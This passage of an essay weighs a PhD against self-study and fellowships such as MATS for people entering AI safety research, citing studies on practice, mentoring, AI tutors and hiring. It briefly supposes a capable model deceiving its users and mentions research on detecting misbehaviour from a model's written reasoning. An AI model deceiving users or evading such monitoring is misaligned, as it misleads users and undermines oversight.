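Macnamara and colleagues also sorted activities by how predictable they are. Practice explained 24% of the variance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in an aircraft. They did not include research, but it probably belongs near the unpredictable end.

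A chess player finds out within hours whether they have won, and can use a computer to check every move. They can play hundreds of games a year and return to the same position until they understand it. A research project might take three months, so a beginner may finish only four in a year, each on a different question. They may not be able to tell from the result whether they made good decisions, because a good idea can fail due to a mistake in the code, and a careless experiment can produce an exciting result by luck.

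Ericsson and colleagues use baseball to explain the difference between performing and practising. A batter may face only five to 15 pitches in a three-hour game, and perhaps one or two of those will test a particular weakness. In three hours of practice with a dedicated pitcher, the same batter can face several hundred. A learner who goes straight from one research project to the next is mostly performing, and might choose a control group or decide whether to abandon an approach only once or twice in each project.

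Some parts of research can provide quick feedback. Learners can write down what they expect from each experiment before running it, and track how often they are right. They can read the opening of a paper, design their own experiment and then compare it with the one the researchers ran. A friend can hide three errors in code that trains a model for them to find. Each of these exercises takes a day or less and gives learners something to check their answer against. Learning which problems deserve months of work takes much longer, and these exercises only partly help.

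A good adviser also shortens the wait for feedback. They can read a plan and explain in ten minutes why it won't work, while a student working alone might take six weeks to find out. This is a strong reason to prefer a PhD if the adviser reads plans promptly.

### Learning with little guidance

*Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (Kirschner, Sweller and Clark, 2006) argues that beginners learn badly when they have to discover things for themselves. People can hold only a few new items in mind at once, and searching for a solution uses up the attention they need to learn from it. Experts don't have this problem, because they can draw on what they already know. Kirschner and colleagues think guidance loses its advantage only once learners know enough to guide themselves. They also warn against assuming that beginners learn best by working the way experts do.

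Hmelo-Silver, Duncan and Chinn (2007), in *Scaffolding and Achievement in Problem-Based and Inquiry Learning*, replied that many courses built around problems provide plenty of guidance through hints, worked models and teachers' questions. They cite a review in which students on such courses knew about as many facts as others and were better at applying them. In an experiment they describe, students learned much more from a lecture on memory if they had first tried to explain real data. But they agree that there is little evidence that learning without guidance works.

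*Let's talk evidence* (de Jong, Lazonder and colleagues, 2023) continued the argument by making the case for combining inquiry with direct instruction. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, Sweller's side still considers explicit teaching essential for novices, but wants more independent problem-solving as they learn. Andy Matuschak's notes on a 2013 review by Lee and Anderson describe how small changes to an experiment could reverse the result.

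A good textbook guides self-study through explanations and worked examples. The risk of studying without guidance is greatest for people who skip the fundamentals and begin with an original project. A mathematician may need almost no help with linear algebra but a lot with debugging a neural network, so it makes sense to seek guidance subject by subject.

### Soares, Ziegler and Olah

People who recommend self-study often mention Nate Soares. He was a software engineer at Google when he began working through MIRI's recommended textbooks in 2013. He posted reviews of them on LessWrong, attended a MIRI workshop, joined the organisation as a researcher in 2014 and became its head in 2015. He already had a computer science degree and a good salary. MIRI had chosen the books, and its researchers met him before they hired him. MIRI also cared less about credentials than most employers do.

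Daniel Ziegler got a job at OpenAI after six weeks of preparation, but he was already an experienced programmer and had started a machine learning PhD at Stanford. He spent the six weeks preparing for an interview, and that would not be enough time for a beginner to learn the field.

Chris Olah is the best example of someone who succeeded without a degree. He left university to help defend an acquaintance who was facing criminal charges, then worked on machine learning independently until he got an internship at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups at the time. He had help from a Thiel Fellowship, which pays young people to work on their own projects instead of attending university, and from the physicist Michael Nielsen, who mentored him.

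These cases prove that a doctorate isn't essential, but not how often self-study works, because nobody has counted the people who tried it and gave up. Three successes would be a 50% success rate if six people had tried, but only 0.5% if 600 had. All three people entered the field before 2020, when it was much smaller, so their cases are a poor guide to the competition a newcomer faces now.

### What AI tutors and coding agents change

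A person studying alone can now get an explanation, an exercise or comments on their code within seconds. This provides some of the immediate feedback that Ericsson and colleagues considered essential. Whether people learn more depends a great deal on how they use this help.

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) compared an AI tutor with well-taught classes for 194 physics students at Harvard. Students learned about twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. The researchers had given the tutor correct solutions and instructed it to guide students one step at a time. The experiment covered only two lessons, so it can't show how much students would remember a year later.

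*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students who practiced with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than those without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without chatbots. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the drop in exam scores, but did not raise them.

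Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) covers something closer to what a research engineer has to learn. They asked 52 programmers, mostly junior ones, to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. People who asked the assistant to explain concepts tended to do better on the quiz than those who let it write everything.

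AI systems have improved a lot since these experiments, and newer ones may be much better tutors, but they are also easier to rely on too much. Learners should probably attempt a problem first, ask for hints or criticism, and then do a similar problem without the assistant. Some employers still hold coding interviews without AI, which is another reason to practise this way.

Coding agents also make a replication weaker evidence of skill, because an agent can do much of a simple one. A learner can let the agent handle routine programming and use the saved weeks to run more experiments, but the final check must be stricter. They should be able to predict what will happen when they change part of the experiment, and find an error that the agent missed. Doctoral students can use the same tools, so AI doesn't favour self-study in every respect. It probably helps self-learners most with basic questions,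 which doctoral students could already ask a colleague.

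## Learning to choose research problems

### Why research taste is hard to learn alone

A chatbot can usually explain why a training run crashed, but it is much less help in choosing between two project ideas when there is only time for one. Choosing well takes research taste, which also covers smaller decisions during a project, such as whether to spend another two weeks on a strange result or when to give up. *rTaste* (2026), a test of this judgement in AI agents, notes that researchers often exercise it by running a small experiment first and using the result to decide whether an idea deserves months of work.

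Taste in problems is probably the hardest research skill to teach oneself, because projects take months and learners see few outcomes. If they reject ten ideas in a year and two of those would have led to important results, they will probably never find out.

A project that works must also produce an answer that is useful to someone. Suppose a learner builds a detector that catches 95% of the false answers a small language model gives to trivia questions. They can measure this within weeks, but it could take years to find out whether the method also catches a far more capable model deceiving its users, which is what anyone in AI safety would want it for.

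### Gleave's argument for a mentor

In a 2024 post, Gleave, Ortega and McGowan defended the PhD as preparation for becoming a research lead. The post mainly gives the opinion of Adam Gleave, who had done a PhD and enjoyed it. He argues that future leads can't practise generating and choosing ideas in isolation, because people who only have ideas rarely succeed in a technical field. Future leads need to work on a variety of projects and see what happens. Good programmers get through more projects, but they still have to learn something from each.

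Testing one research idea can easily take six months, but an experienced mentor can often tell straight away how promising it is. Over two years, a person working alone might complete four projects. A student who takes a new proposal to a mentor every other week would have about 50 of them judged in that time, and could still complete several projects.

The mentor's reasons matter as well. If a mentor says an experiment has no fair comparison group, the student can check later ideas for the same fault. Gleave advises students to learn to predict the judgement and reasoning of as many good researchers as they can, including postdocs and senior students. Students will probably end up disagreeing with their adviser about some things, which Gleave takes as a sign that they are becoming a lead.

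He thinks universities are good places to learn to choose research problems. Advisers have to provide at least some guidance, and they benefit when their students do well. With a hands-off adviser, a student has time to try two or more ambitious research agendas. Contributors at companies and non-profits usually get less practice at choosing problems.

### How often mentors are right

A mentor's verdict on an idea can be wrong. Suppose half of all ideas work, and a mentor is equally likely to misjudge good ideas and bad ones. A completed project with a clear result provides one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. A verdict that is right with probability *p* provides 1 − H(*p*) bits, where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

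| How often the mentor is right | Bits per verdict | Completed projects that 50 verdicts are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 1.5 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 6 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 14 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 27 |

This model is crude. It leaves out the mentor's reasons, and it overstates how much students learn from completed projects, many of which end without a clear answer. It also treats the mentor's mistakes as random. A mentor who always overrates complicated methods will teach students to overrate them too, and more meetings will make this worse. But the model does show how much accuracy matters, since a mentor who is right 80% of the time provides more than nine times as much information as one who is right 60% of the time.

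Unfortunately, experts may not be very good at predicting which methods will work better. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si et al., 2025) tested 25 researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language. They read descriptions of two methods compared in the same paper and predicted which had done better on a set of standard tests. Five researchers judged each of 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes per pair. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Counting only the most accurate person on each topic, chosen after the results were known, raised this to 60%.

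The researchers didn't agree much with each other either. Each person's answer matched the majority about 75% of the time, but five people answering by coin toss would match their majority about 69% of the time. A student who asks five experts to choose between two sensible ideas can therefore expect to hear both answers.

These results probably understate what a mentor can do for a beginner. With only 45 pairs, the true accuracy could be 60%. The researchers couldn't ask questions, and at least one of them had published only two papers. The pairs were also difficult, because both methods were good enough for someone to have built and tested them. A beginner's proposal might have a fault that an expert would notice immediately, such as using the same data for training and testing.

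In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) compared experts' scores for research ideas before and after someone had carried them out. They randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours on each. Some ideas came from other researchers and some from an AI system, and the reviewers didn't know which were which. In most cases, the scores for an idea correlated only weakly with the scores for the finished project. The average excitement score for the AI system's ideas fell from 5.7 out of 10 to 3.9, while the average for human ideas hardly changed. The scores for finished projects were also reviewers' opinions rather than objective measures, so disagreement between reviewers may explain part of the weak correlation.

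Gleave says that mentors can steer students away from dead ends, which is more convincing than the idea that they can predict which projects will succeed. A student should take a mentor's specific objections very seriously but shouldn't rely too much on their enthusiasm. If two ideas survive a mentor's criticism, a small experiment would probably help the student choose between them more than another meeting.

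### What a PhD teaches less well

Gleave doesn't think most people in AI safety should do a PhD. Like 80,000 Hours, he would rather see future contributors to experimental research start as engineers, because they learn how to carry out projects more quickly on a great team than in a university. He thinks a PhD is of limited use for project management, communications and running organisations. Even a future research lead may benefit from a year or two as a contributor first. New PhD students often start by helping a more senior student or postdoc, and someone who already has that experience might be able to skip this stage.

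Gleave also says that a PhD is excellent for learning to predict whether a project will work, but does very little to help students judge whether the result matters for safety. Unless other students or academics in their department care about safety, they have to learn this from safety conferences, internships or working alongside safety researchers. Gleave suggests keeping a list of ideas and writing one- or two-page proposals for the best ones. Safety researchers can then say whether a proposal would help if it worked, and other AI researchers can say whether it is likely to work. He also recommends reading groups where people can present half-formed ideas, because it is discouraging to work hard on an idea and then see it rejected.

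*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* argues that companies are better placed to choose useful research problems. Their employees hear about safety problems as they arise and learn what evidence would persuade decision-makers. Academics often have to guess, and may spend years on a problem that nobody else needs solved. Pressure to publish makes this worse. This is a good reason for a student to spend at least one summer on a company's safety team, but someone studying at home is no closer to these decisions than a doctoral student.

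### Developing taste outside a university

People who don't do a PhD have to find mentors themselves. Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week, although a few learn exceptionally quickly on their own. Comments on a document every three months are unlikely to be enough. An hour every other week is 26 hours a year, which is a lot to ask of a busy stranger.

A commenter on Gleave's post objected that mentors are easier to find than the post suggests, saying that many are keen to give newcomers half an hour a week through programmes like MATS, which regularly adds new mentors. Another replied that these arrangements are temporary, while a PhD can provide several years of mentoring. Half an hour a week for 12 weeks is six hours. The first commenter thought many MATS mentors would be happy to continue afterwards, but knew of no figures on how often they do.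 Before a fellowship ends, fellows should therefore ask their mentors to keep meeting them for an hour a month.

The choice of field also affects how much a person needs a mentor. Gleave thinks that working alone may be only a modest disadvantage in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what individual parts of a neural network do. Researchers in this field can often test an idea on a small public model in an afternoon. Working without a mentor is a much bigger disadvantage in fields where projects take a long time to build, or where no experiment can settle the question. Theoretical safety research is therefore particularly difficult to learn alone, even though it needs hardly any equipment.

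AI systems might eventually provide some of the missing verdicts. Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas and let it search older papers. It was correct on 64.4% of the pairs that the experts had judged, and on 77% of the full set of 1,585. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports 77.1% for a much smaller model with similar training, on a different set of pairs. A tool like this could help someone working alone decide which of two methods to try first, but not whether the problem is worth solving.

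An ordinary chatbot is harder to trust. The general-purpose models that Wen and colleagues tested were about as good as random guessing, and although today's models are far more capable, their taste still seems to lag behind that of human researchers. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals from six current models with the work of human researchers. The models reached only 18% of the human level at matching the ideas a research community pursued. In a blind review, experts thought the AI proposals fell furthest behind human papers in their chances of success and least in presentation, so a learner could easily mistake a well-written proposal for a good one. It is safer to ask a chatbot for the three most likely reasons an idea will fail, and then check each one.

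### Objections to learning from an adviser

*Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* starts from the same premise as Gleave, that people learn best from quick feedback, but reaches the opposite conclusion. Its writer quit a PhD in technical AI safety in Germany and is less confident that the advice applies elsewhere. Doctoral projects last months or years, and students may not find out until long after finishing their work whether anyone will publish or use it. They often work alone, with perhaps one supervision meeting a week. Their supervisor may not be an expert in their area, because one person supervises many students on different topics. Companies and non-profits usually offer more frequent meetings and a team to learn from.

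An hour a week would be twice Gleave's minimum, so the disagreement is about how useful the meetings are. The writer accepts that a PhD builds research taste, because students can try their own ideas, see them fail and try others, which they couldn't do if a boss chose their work. The writer also thinks a great mentor matters more than the type of organisation. Jobs usually seem to give faster feedback on how to do a task, and PhDs more practice at choosing one.

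This isn't true of every job. One commenter on Gleave's post has no undergraduate degree, published machine learning papers without much mentoring, and then joined OpenAI. They get direct guidance from a manager and have spent a lot of time exploring their own research directions, but they warn that their case is unusual. Another commenter thought five years as a research engineer probably teaches research skills slightly better than most PhDs do.

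A commenter with a PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience estimated that students usually spend less than 1% of their time learning to develop and evaluate research programmes. However, 1% of a 10,000-hour PhD is 100 hours, or about an hour every other week for four years. A student could therefore get Gleave's minimum and still spend almost all their time on something else. The estimate is a stronger reason not to count on five years of training in research taste than it is to doubt the value of the meetings.

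The most serious objection is that advisers can teach the wrong things. One commenter said that many PhDs teach students bad methods and a style of writing meant to sound clever rather than explain clearly, and sometimes give them an incentive to commit fraud. If the only adviser available doesn't produce clear, honest and good research, the commenter thinks almost any other job would be better preparation.

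Gleave sympathises with much of this, and tells applicants to read an adviser's work closely and ask the adviser's students hard questions before accepting an offer. But he disagrees that a PhD is worthless without an excellent adviser. Even then, he says, students will learn to compare a new method with a simple baseline, repeat each experiment with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run), and report confidence intervals, which show how uncertain a result is. He often finds these practices missing from AI safety research by people who have neither done a PhD nor worked closely with an experienced researcher.

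Suppose a new training method scores 71% and the old one 68%. If the old method scores anywhere from 65% to 72% with different random seeds, the improvement may be luck. A person studying alone could learn to check for this in a few days, but nobody will send back their report if they forget. A strict reader is useful for this reason, but the need for one doesn't justify spending five years with an adviser who has bad judgement.

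Gleave adds that most of the people he has seen study under flawed advisers became fine researchers. He admits this may be because universities had selected able people. The students also had classes, peer review and other people in the lab to learn from.

### How much advisers and departments affect students

Good advisers attract good students, so their students would probably do well anyway. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) gets around this problem by studying the dismissal of professors in Nazi Germany. In April 1933, the government passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most German professors. About 18% of the country's mathematics professors lost their posts within two years. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 and Berlin lost five of its 13, while many other departments lost none.

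Waldinger used records of all 690 people who received a mathematics PhD from a German university between 1923 and 1938. He measured a department's quality by how often other researchers cited its professors' papers. He compared how students' results changed in departments that lost professors with how they changed elsewhere. The table shows the estimated effect of raising a department's quality by one standard deviation, which is a typical difference between a department and the average.

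| Outcome | Average for all students | Effect of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Published the thesis in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had any later citations | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These are large effects. Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010) reports that the research ruled out the possibility that students suffered only because the remaining professors had less time for them. The students of highly cited professors suffered most. Some departments lost weaker-than-average professors, which raised the average quality of those who remained and helps to separate the effect of quality from the disruption of losing staff.

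Established scientists seem to have been much less affected. Waldinger's *Peer effects in science*, which uses the same dismissals, finds no evidence that physicists, chemists and mathematicians became less productive after losing good colleagues in their department. Having excellent people nearby may therefore matter most while someone is still learning.

It is unclear how far these results apply to machine learning today. Waldinger thinks German mathematics was organised much like modern research, with journals, conferences and letters of recommendation. But the study measures academic success, which a famous professor can improve by writing a letter as well as by teaching good judgement. It also includes only people who finished a PhD, so it can't show whether they would have done better without one.

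Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, compared individual mentors using records of 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They matched mentors who later won a scientific prize with others who had looked equally good until then on 11 measures, including publications, citations and the rank of their university. The two groups' students should therefore have been about equally able, and they did get first jobs at similarly ranked universities.

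Ma and colleagues found that students who graduated before their mentor won a prize were 5.2 times as likely to win one themselves as students of other mentors, or 2.1 times as likely after adjusting for differences between mentors and students. Students of future prizewinners were also 1.4 times as likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences. Some of the adjustments may hide part of the mentor's effect, because they include the students' own citations, which a good mentor might have improved. But the students may have recognised an ability in their mentors that the records don't show, in which case selection explains part of the gap. The students weren't randomly assigned to mentors, so this is weaker evidence than the German study.

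For about ten years after graduating, the students of future prizewinners were cited less than the others, averaging 28 citations a year compared with 37. After that, they were cited more. This is roughly what one would expect if part of what they had learned was taste, because a good choice of problem may take years to produce results. It also means that an adviser whose recent students have published the most papers is not necessarily the best teacher.

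Ma and colleagues found that students did better when they worked on different topics from their mentor and coauthored a smaller share of their papers with that mentor. This fits Gleave's advice to learn how an adviser thinks and then become independent, although students' ability may explain both their independence and their success. Students also did better when their mentor had fewer students, so a famous professor with many students may not be the best choice.

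### Choosing between a weak programme and no programme

The German estimates suggest that in a department one standard deviation below average, 11% of students would publish their thesis in a top journal instead of 24%, and 9% would become professors instead of 19%. A weak programme may therefore provide only about half of these benefits while taking as many years. No study compares weak programmes with self-study, but arguments based on what students learn from leading researchers don't fully apply to weak programmes. Gleave himself thinks an engineering job at a top safety non-profit is probably better than a PhD at a low-ranked university where nobody works on safety.

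A good adviser can still make a lower-ranked department worthwhile. Applicants could ask several of the adviser's current students how many hours they spent with the adviser last month, when the adviser last talked them out of a project, and whether they now think the adviser was right. If the students can't remember the adviser commenting on a project before it started, a PhD with that adviser lacks the main advantage Gleave claims for PhDs.

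A researcher can still succeed after having a poor PhD adviser. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard et al., 2018) studied 18,856 biomedical researchers and found that their postdoctoral mentors contributed more to their success than their PhD advisers did. All of them had done both a PhD and a postdoc, so the finding may not apply to people without a PhD. But it suggests that people can still learn a lot from a mentor they meet in their late twenties or thirties, and that someone with only a weak PhD offer could reasonably take a job and look for a mentor there instead.

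## Getting hired in AI safety with and without a PhD

### What employers look for

A job with a good mentor may be better training than a weak PhD, but such jobs are scarce. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. Technical organisations were mainly short of senior researchers who could supervise others. Plenty of talented juniors want to join, but each senior researcher can mentor only a few before the mentoring gets worse, so organisations often can't take more even when they have the money. Instead, they hire people who need very little supervision and can contribute straight away. Some larger organisations had enough supervisors but no permission to add staff.

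Few advertised AI safety roles are clearly open to newcomers, whether or not they have a PhD. According to AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026), eight AI safety organisations were advertising 69 roles on 17 June. Only 6% were clearly open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. The rest mostly gave no sign of seniority, so some of them may suit newcomers too. Only 11 of the 69 adverts specified a minimum number of years of experience, with a median of four. An employer might count years of PhD research towards this minimum, but probably not a year of self-study.

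Employers gave the most weight to having worked with a candidate or to a strong endorsement from a colleague they trusted. MATS reports that they learn more from this than from credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references are of little use to them because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

Employers have nothing to compare a reference with if they don't know the professor who wrote it. Suppose an adviser has recommended six students to the same safety team and called only two exceptional. If both turned out very well, the team will take the adviser's next recommendation seriously. Praise from a professor the team has never heard of might be just as accurate, but the team can't tell. Someone choosing between PhD offers should therefore ask where each adviser's former students work and whether the adviser writes papers with people in AI safety.

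A PhD adviser whom employers trust can be an extremely good referee, because the adviser has years to see how a student works. Some of the people MATS interviewed said a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

Employers also wanted research taste, which MATS describes as perhaps the most essential and elusive skill. AI agents now write a lot of the code, and senior engineers get much more out of them than junior ones, who often accept badly designed code without noticing. The employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people to carry out technical work, and more people with research taste and good judgement who can direct AI systems.

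This is a change from early 2024, when MATS did 31 similar interviews. It sorted researchers into Iterators, who quickly run experiments on an existing agenda; Connectors, who come up with new research directions; and Amplifiers, who manage people and projects. Employers mostly wanted Iterators, and small organisations wanted almost no additional Connectors because the founder had usually supplied the ideas. In the 2025 interviews, employers still preferred Iterators, but most technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the experiments.

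If they are right, this favours the PhD, since it gives people more practice at choosing problems than most junior jobs do. But planning five years around such a forecast would be risky. The people MATS interviewed in 2024 disagreed about what the field would need later. When a reader of the newer report asked whether anyone had checked how accurate the earlier one had been, MATS replied that it had not formally done so.

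MATS chose which organisations to interview and summarised its impressions instead of counting answers. It also runs a fellowship, so it has an interest in finding that fellowships matter. The finding about references is easier to believe than the forecasts, because an organisation short of supervisors has an obvious reason to want strong evidence that a new employee can work alone.

### What job adverts require

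Adverts for technical safety jobs in 2026 usually accepted experience in place of a degree. Four large employers worded this differently:

- **Anthropic** required at least a bachelor's degree in a related field "or equivalent experience" in Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. It listed formal credentials among the things candidates did not need, but wanted significant engineering experience and some experience of AI research. For another role, training models to be more honest, Anthropic asked for a master's degree, a PhD or equivalent experience.
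- **OpenAI** asked for "a PhD or equivalent experience in research" in OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment*. It did not mention a degree in OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*, a job studying whether people can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. There it wanted hands-on experience of training, evaluating or debugging large models.
- **Google DeepMind** asked for a bachelor's degree or equivalent practical experience, plus three years of software or machine learning work, in Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment* (2026). The requirements in DeepMind's *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training* (2026) were a PhD or equivalent practical experience, six years of relevant work and at least one scientific publication.
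- **The AI Security Institute**, part of the British government, did not ask for any degree in AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*. It wanted a record of good work, which could include blog posts as well as papers, and required research taste of its research scientists. It counted training through MATS or a similar programme as a useful sign.

None of these employers explains what experience is equivalent to a PhD, so applicants without the degree have to persuade whoever reads their application that they meet the requirement. Two or three years as a research engineer, with a couple of papers, might well be enough, but one replication and a blog post are unlikely to be.

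The job title also matters. DeepMind's engineer role required less formal education than its scientist role, though the scientist role was much more senior. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute each used a single advert for engineers and scientists. So a person without a PhD may find it easier to move from carrying out other people's research to leading their own at an employer that doesn't separate the two roles.

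A job advert doesn't show whom a team actually hires. According to *Shape how AI meets the world*, about half of Anthropic's technical staff have PhDs, and some of their colleagues never went to college. It is hard to tell from this how much a PhD helps. If 20% of applicants had PhDs, an applicant with one would be four times as likely to get a job as an applicant without one, but if half had them, the two would be equally likely. Even in the first case, the people with PhDs may have been hired for abilities they had before they enrolled.

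AI companies need engineers to build safety methods into products without making the models worse at other tasks. MATS found that companies mostly fill these roles with engineers they already employ, who know the company's systems. Someone who wants such a job would prepare better by working as a software engineer for a few years than by doing a PhD or self-study.

### Where a doctorate still counts

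Universities rarely appoint professors in computer science or mathematics who don't have a doctorate. In Waldinger's study of German mathematicians, students from better departments were much more likely to become full professors. The university's reputation therefore matters more for someone who wants to be a professor than for someone who plans to join a company.

Professors can also train other people, which AI safety organisations lack the capacity to do. A professor who supervises five students at a time might train 20 or more researchers over a career. This is a good reason for some people to aim for a university job, even if they could join a company sooner.

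Government jobs vary in the qualifications they require. The AI Security Institute did not ask for a degree for its *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* job either, but it wanted deep experience with biological AI models and a good knowledge of computational biology. Few people acquire this without graduate study or several years in a laboratory or company. The successful candidate also needs security clearance, which normally requires five years of living in the UK, or around ten for the higher level. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, asked for a PhD or equivalent experience for a job in defence and national security, as well as professional experience.

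The relevant PhD for policy research may not be technical. DeepMind accepted doctorates in law, philosophy, economics, political science and several other subjects for its *Research Scientist, Social Sciences, Post-AGI Research* job (2026). As with its technical jobs, it also accepted equivalent practical experience.

The policy organisations that MATS interviewed were more worried that many technically strong candidates didn't understand how government works, such as what each agency does or how a regulation comes about. People mostly learn this by working in or near a government, so five years on a thesis or a year of reading at home could leave them no better prepared. MATS interviewed fewer people in policy than in technical work, so this finding is less certain. A doctorate may still help someone who advises officials, because officials often can't judge technical work and have to rely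 on credentials.

### Fellowships as a third route

A fellowship can provide a mentor, a finished project and a reference within a few months. PhD students hope to get much the same things from an adviser, and people studying alone have the most trouble getting them.

In its winter 2027 programme, MATS will pay fellows $6,400 a month for 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London, and cover housing, meals, travel and computing. Fellows can then apply for an extension of six to 12 months, and more than 80% of those who apply get one. Someone who does both will have had nine to 15 months of supervised research, which largely addresses the complaint that three months is too short to judge a person. MATS takes about 120 people at a time and moved to three rounds a year in 2026.

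Anthropic runs a similar programme that lasts four months. Applicants need strong Python skills but no PhD, published papers or machine learning experience, according to USC Viterbi's *Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026). University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* lists a stipend of $3,850 a week and reports that over 80% of fellows in one earlier round produced papers. More than 35% of past fellows went on to work full-time at Anthropic. The programme lets the company see possible employees at work, which is the kind of evidence that employers in the MATS interviews valued most.

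MATS reports that it has 631 alumni and that 75% of those who finished before 2026 now work in AI safety or security. When it had 446 alumni, it put the share at about 80%. The difference is small enough that it may come from rounding or from counting people differently.

A fellowship doesn't always lead straight to a job. Among 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes, including MATS, 11.1% did another fellowship afterwards and 12.4% had done one before. For MATS alone, the figures were 6.9% and 15.1%. Some of the 647 were still in their first fellowship, so more may do a second later. Some people may do a second fellowship because they couldn't find work, and others because another six months of training makes sense for them. A person leaving a PhD place or a job for a fellowship should have enough savings to cover a gap afterwards.

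Many people combine a fellowship with a PhD. In four rounds of applications before summer 2026, between 20% and 28% of applicants to MATS had a doctoral level of education, according to MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. The figure for summer 2026 was only 8%, but the percentages for that round add up to 75%, compared with about 100% for earlier rounds. MATS probably changed how it recorded education, so the drop doesn't show that people with doctorates have stopped applying. Other fellows start a PhD later, when they may have a better idea of what they want to study and with whom.

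MATS also has a new Residency, one part of which is a two-year job for people who want to develop their own research agenda in a staff role "rather than a PhD or postdoc". MATS plans to take up to 30 residents a year across all three parts of the programme. Applicants don't need conventional credentials, but they do need a substantial body of work, which a newcomer would have to build first. That makes the Residency closer to the last two years of a PhD than to the first two.

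### How MATS chooses its fellows

MATS is hard to get into. For summer 2026, it received 2,203 applications, mentors ranked 189 applicants, and 126 (5.7%) got offers, according to MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions*. By comparison, the number of PhD applicants who get a funded place varies widely between departments, and applicants usually apply to several at once.

These figures come from a detailed, unsigned analysis dated 10 May 2026, which MATS (2026) used to plan its next round. It mentions a Sanyu, presumably Sanyu Rajakumar, who runs the application process according to the MATS staff page *Sanyu Rajakumar*. It also mentions saving something to "project memory", which suggests that an AI system wrote much of it for the staff. The text sometimes contradicts the tables, so it is safer to rely on the tables.

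In the summer 2026 MATS round, language models scored the written applications before mentors saw them. For applicants who wanted to do experiments, research skills made up half the score, technical skills 35%, and soft skills such as communication 15%. MATS reduced the research score if the applicant's experience was in a different area from the projects they had applied for, multiplying it by 0.85 for a neighbouring area and by 0.6 for a distant one.

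This rule can greatly lower the score of someone with a PhD in another subject. Suppose a physicist earns 9 out of 10 for research skills, and a self-taught applicant who has finished one good project on language models earns 6 (both scores are invented). If MATS considers physics a distant field, the physicist's score falls to 5.4, while the self-taught applicant's stays at 6. A doctorate therefore counts for considerably more if the student has done at least one project related to AI safety.

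Applicants to MATS could name two referees, and their chances depended on where those referees worked. The first three columns of figures below come from MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* and cover everyone who applied for summer 2026. The last two come from MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* and give mentors' average ratings of 86 fellows in the previous round, on a scale of about one to ten.

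| Where the referee worked | Applicants with such a referee | Ranked by a mentor, with | Ranked by a mentor, without | Later rating, with | Later rating, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 250 | 19.6% | 7.2% | 7.65 | 7.31 |
| University, AI or machine learning | 772 | 11.3% | 7.1% | 7.18 | 7.67 |
| University, other science or engineering | 444 | 9.7% | 8.3% | 7.90 | 7.38 |
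| AI company or similar | 324 | 10.2% | 8.3% | 7.19 | 7.52 |
| Other industry | 296 | 4.4% | 9.2% | 7.15 | 7.46 |

People with a referee at an AI safety organisation were nearly three times as likely to reach a mentor's list. The reference may explain only part of this, because people who know someone in the field have usually done relevant work already. A reference from a machine learning professor also seems to help, but much less.

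The same references were only weakly related to how well fellows did once they arrived. Fellows with a referee in AI safety got slightly higher ratings, but knowing this did not improve predictions once MATS had accounted for its reviewers' scores. Fellows with a referee in academic machine learning got slightly lower ratings. This doesn't mean PhD students make worse fellows, since many of those referees had probably taught undergraduates, and the groups are small (only nine fellows had a referee from another science, for example).

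Applications as a whole did not predict ratings very well either. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined fellows' education, their score on a programming test called CodeSignal, counts of their skills and, in the later two rounds, reviewers' scores. The table shows how much of the variance in ratings these explained together.

| Round | Fellows | Variance explained by the application | Roughly what random numbers would explain |
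|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 57 | 8% | 9% |
| Eighth | 67 | 34% | 14% |
| Ninth | 55 | 26% | 17% |

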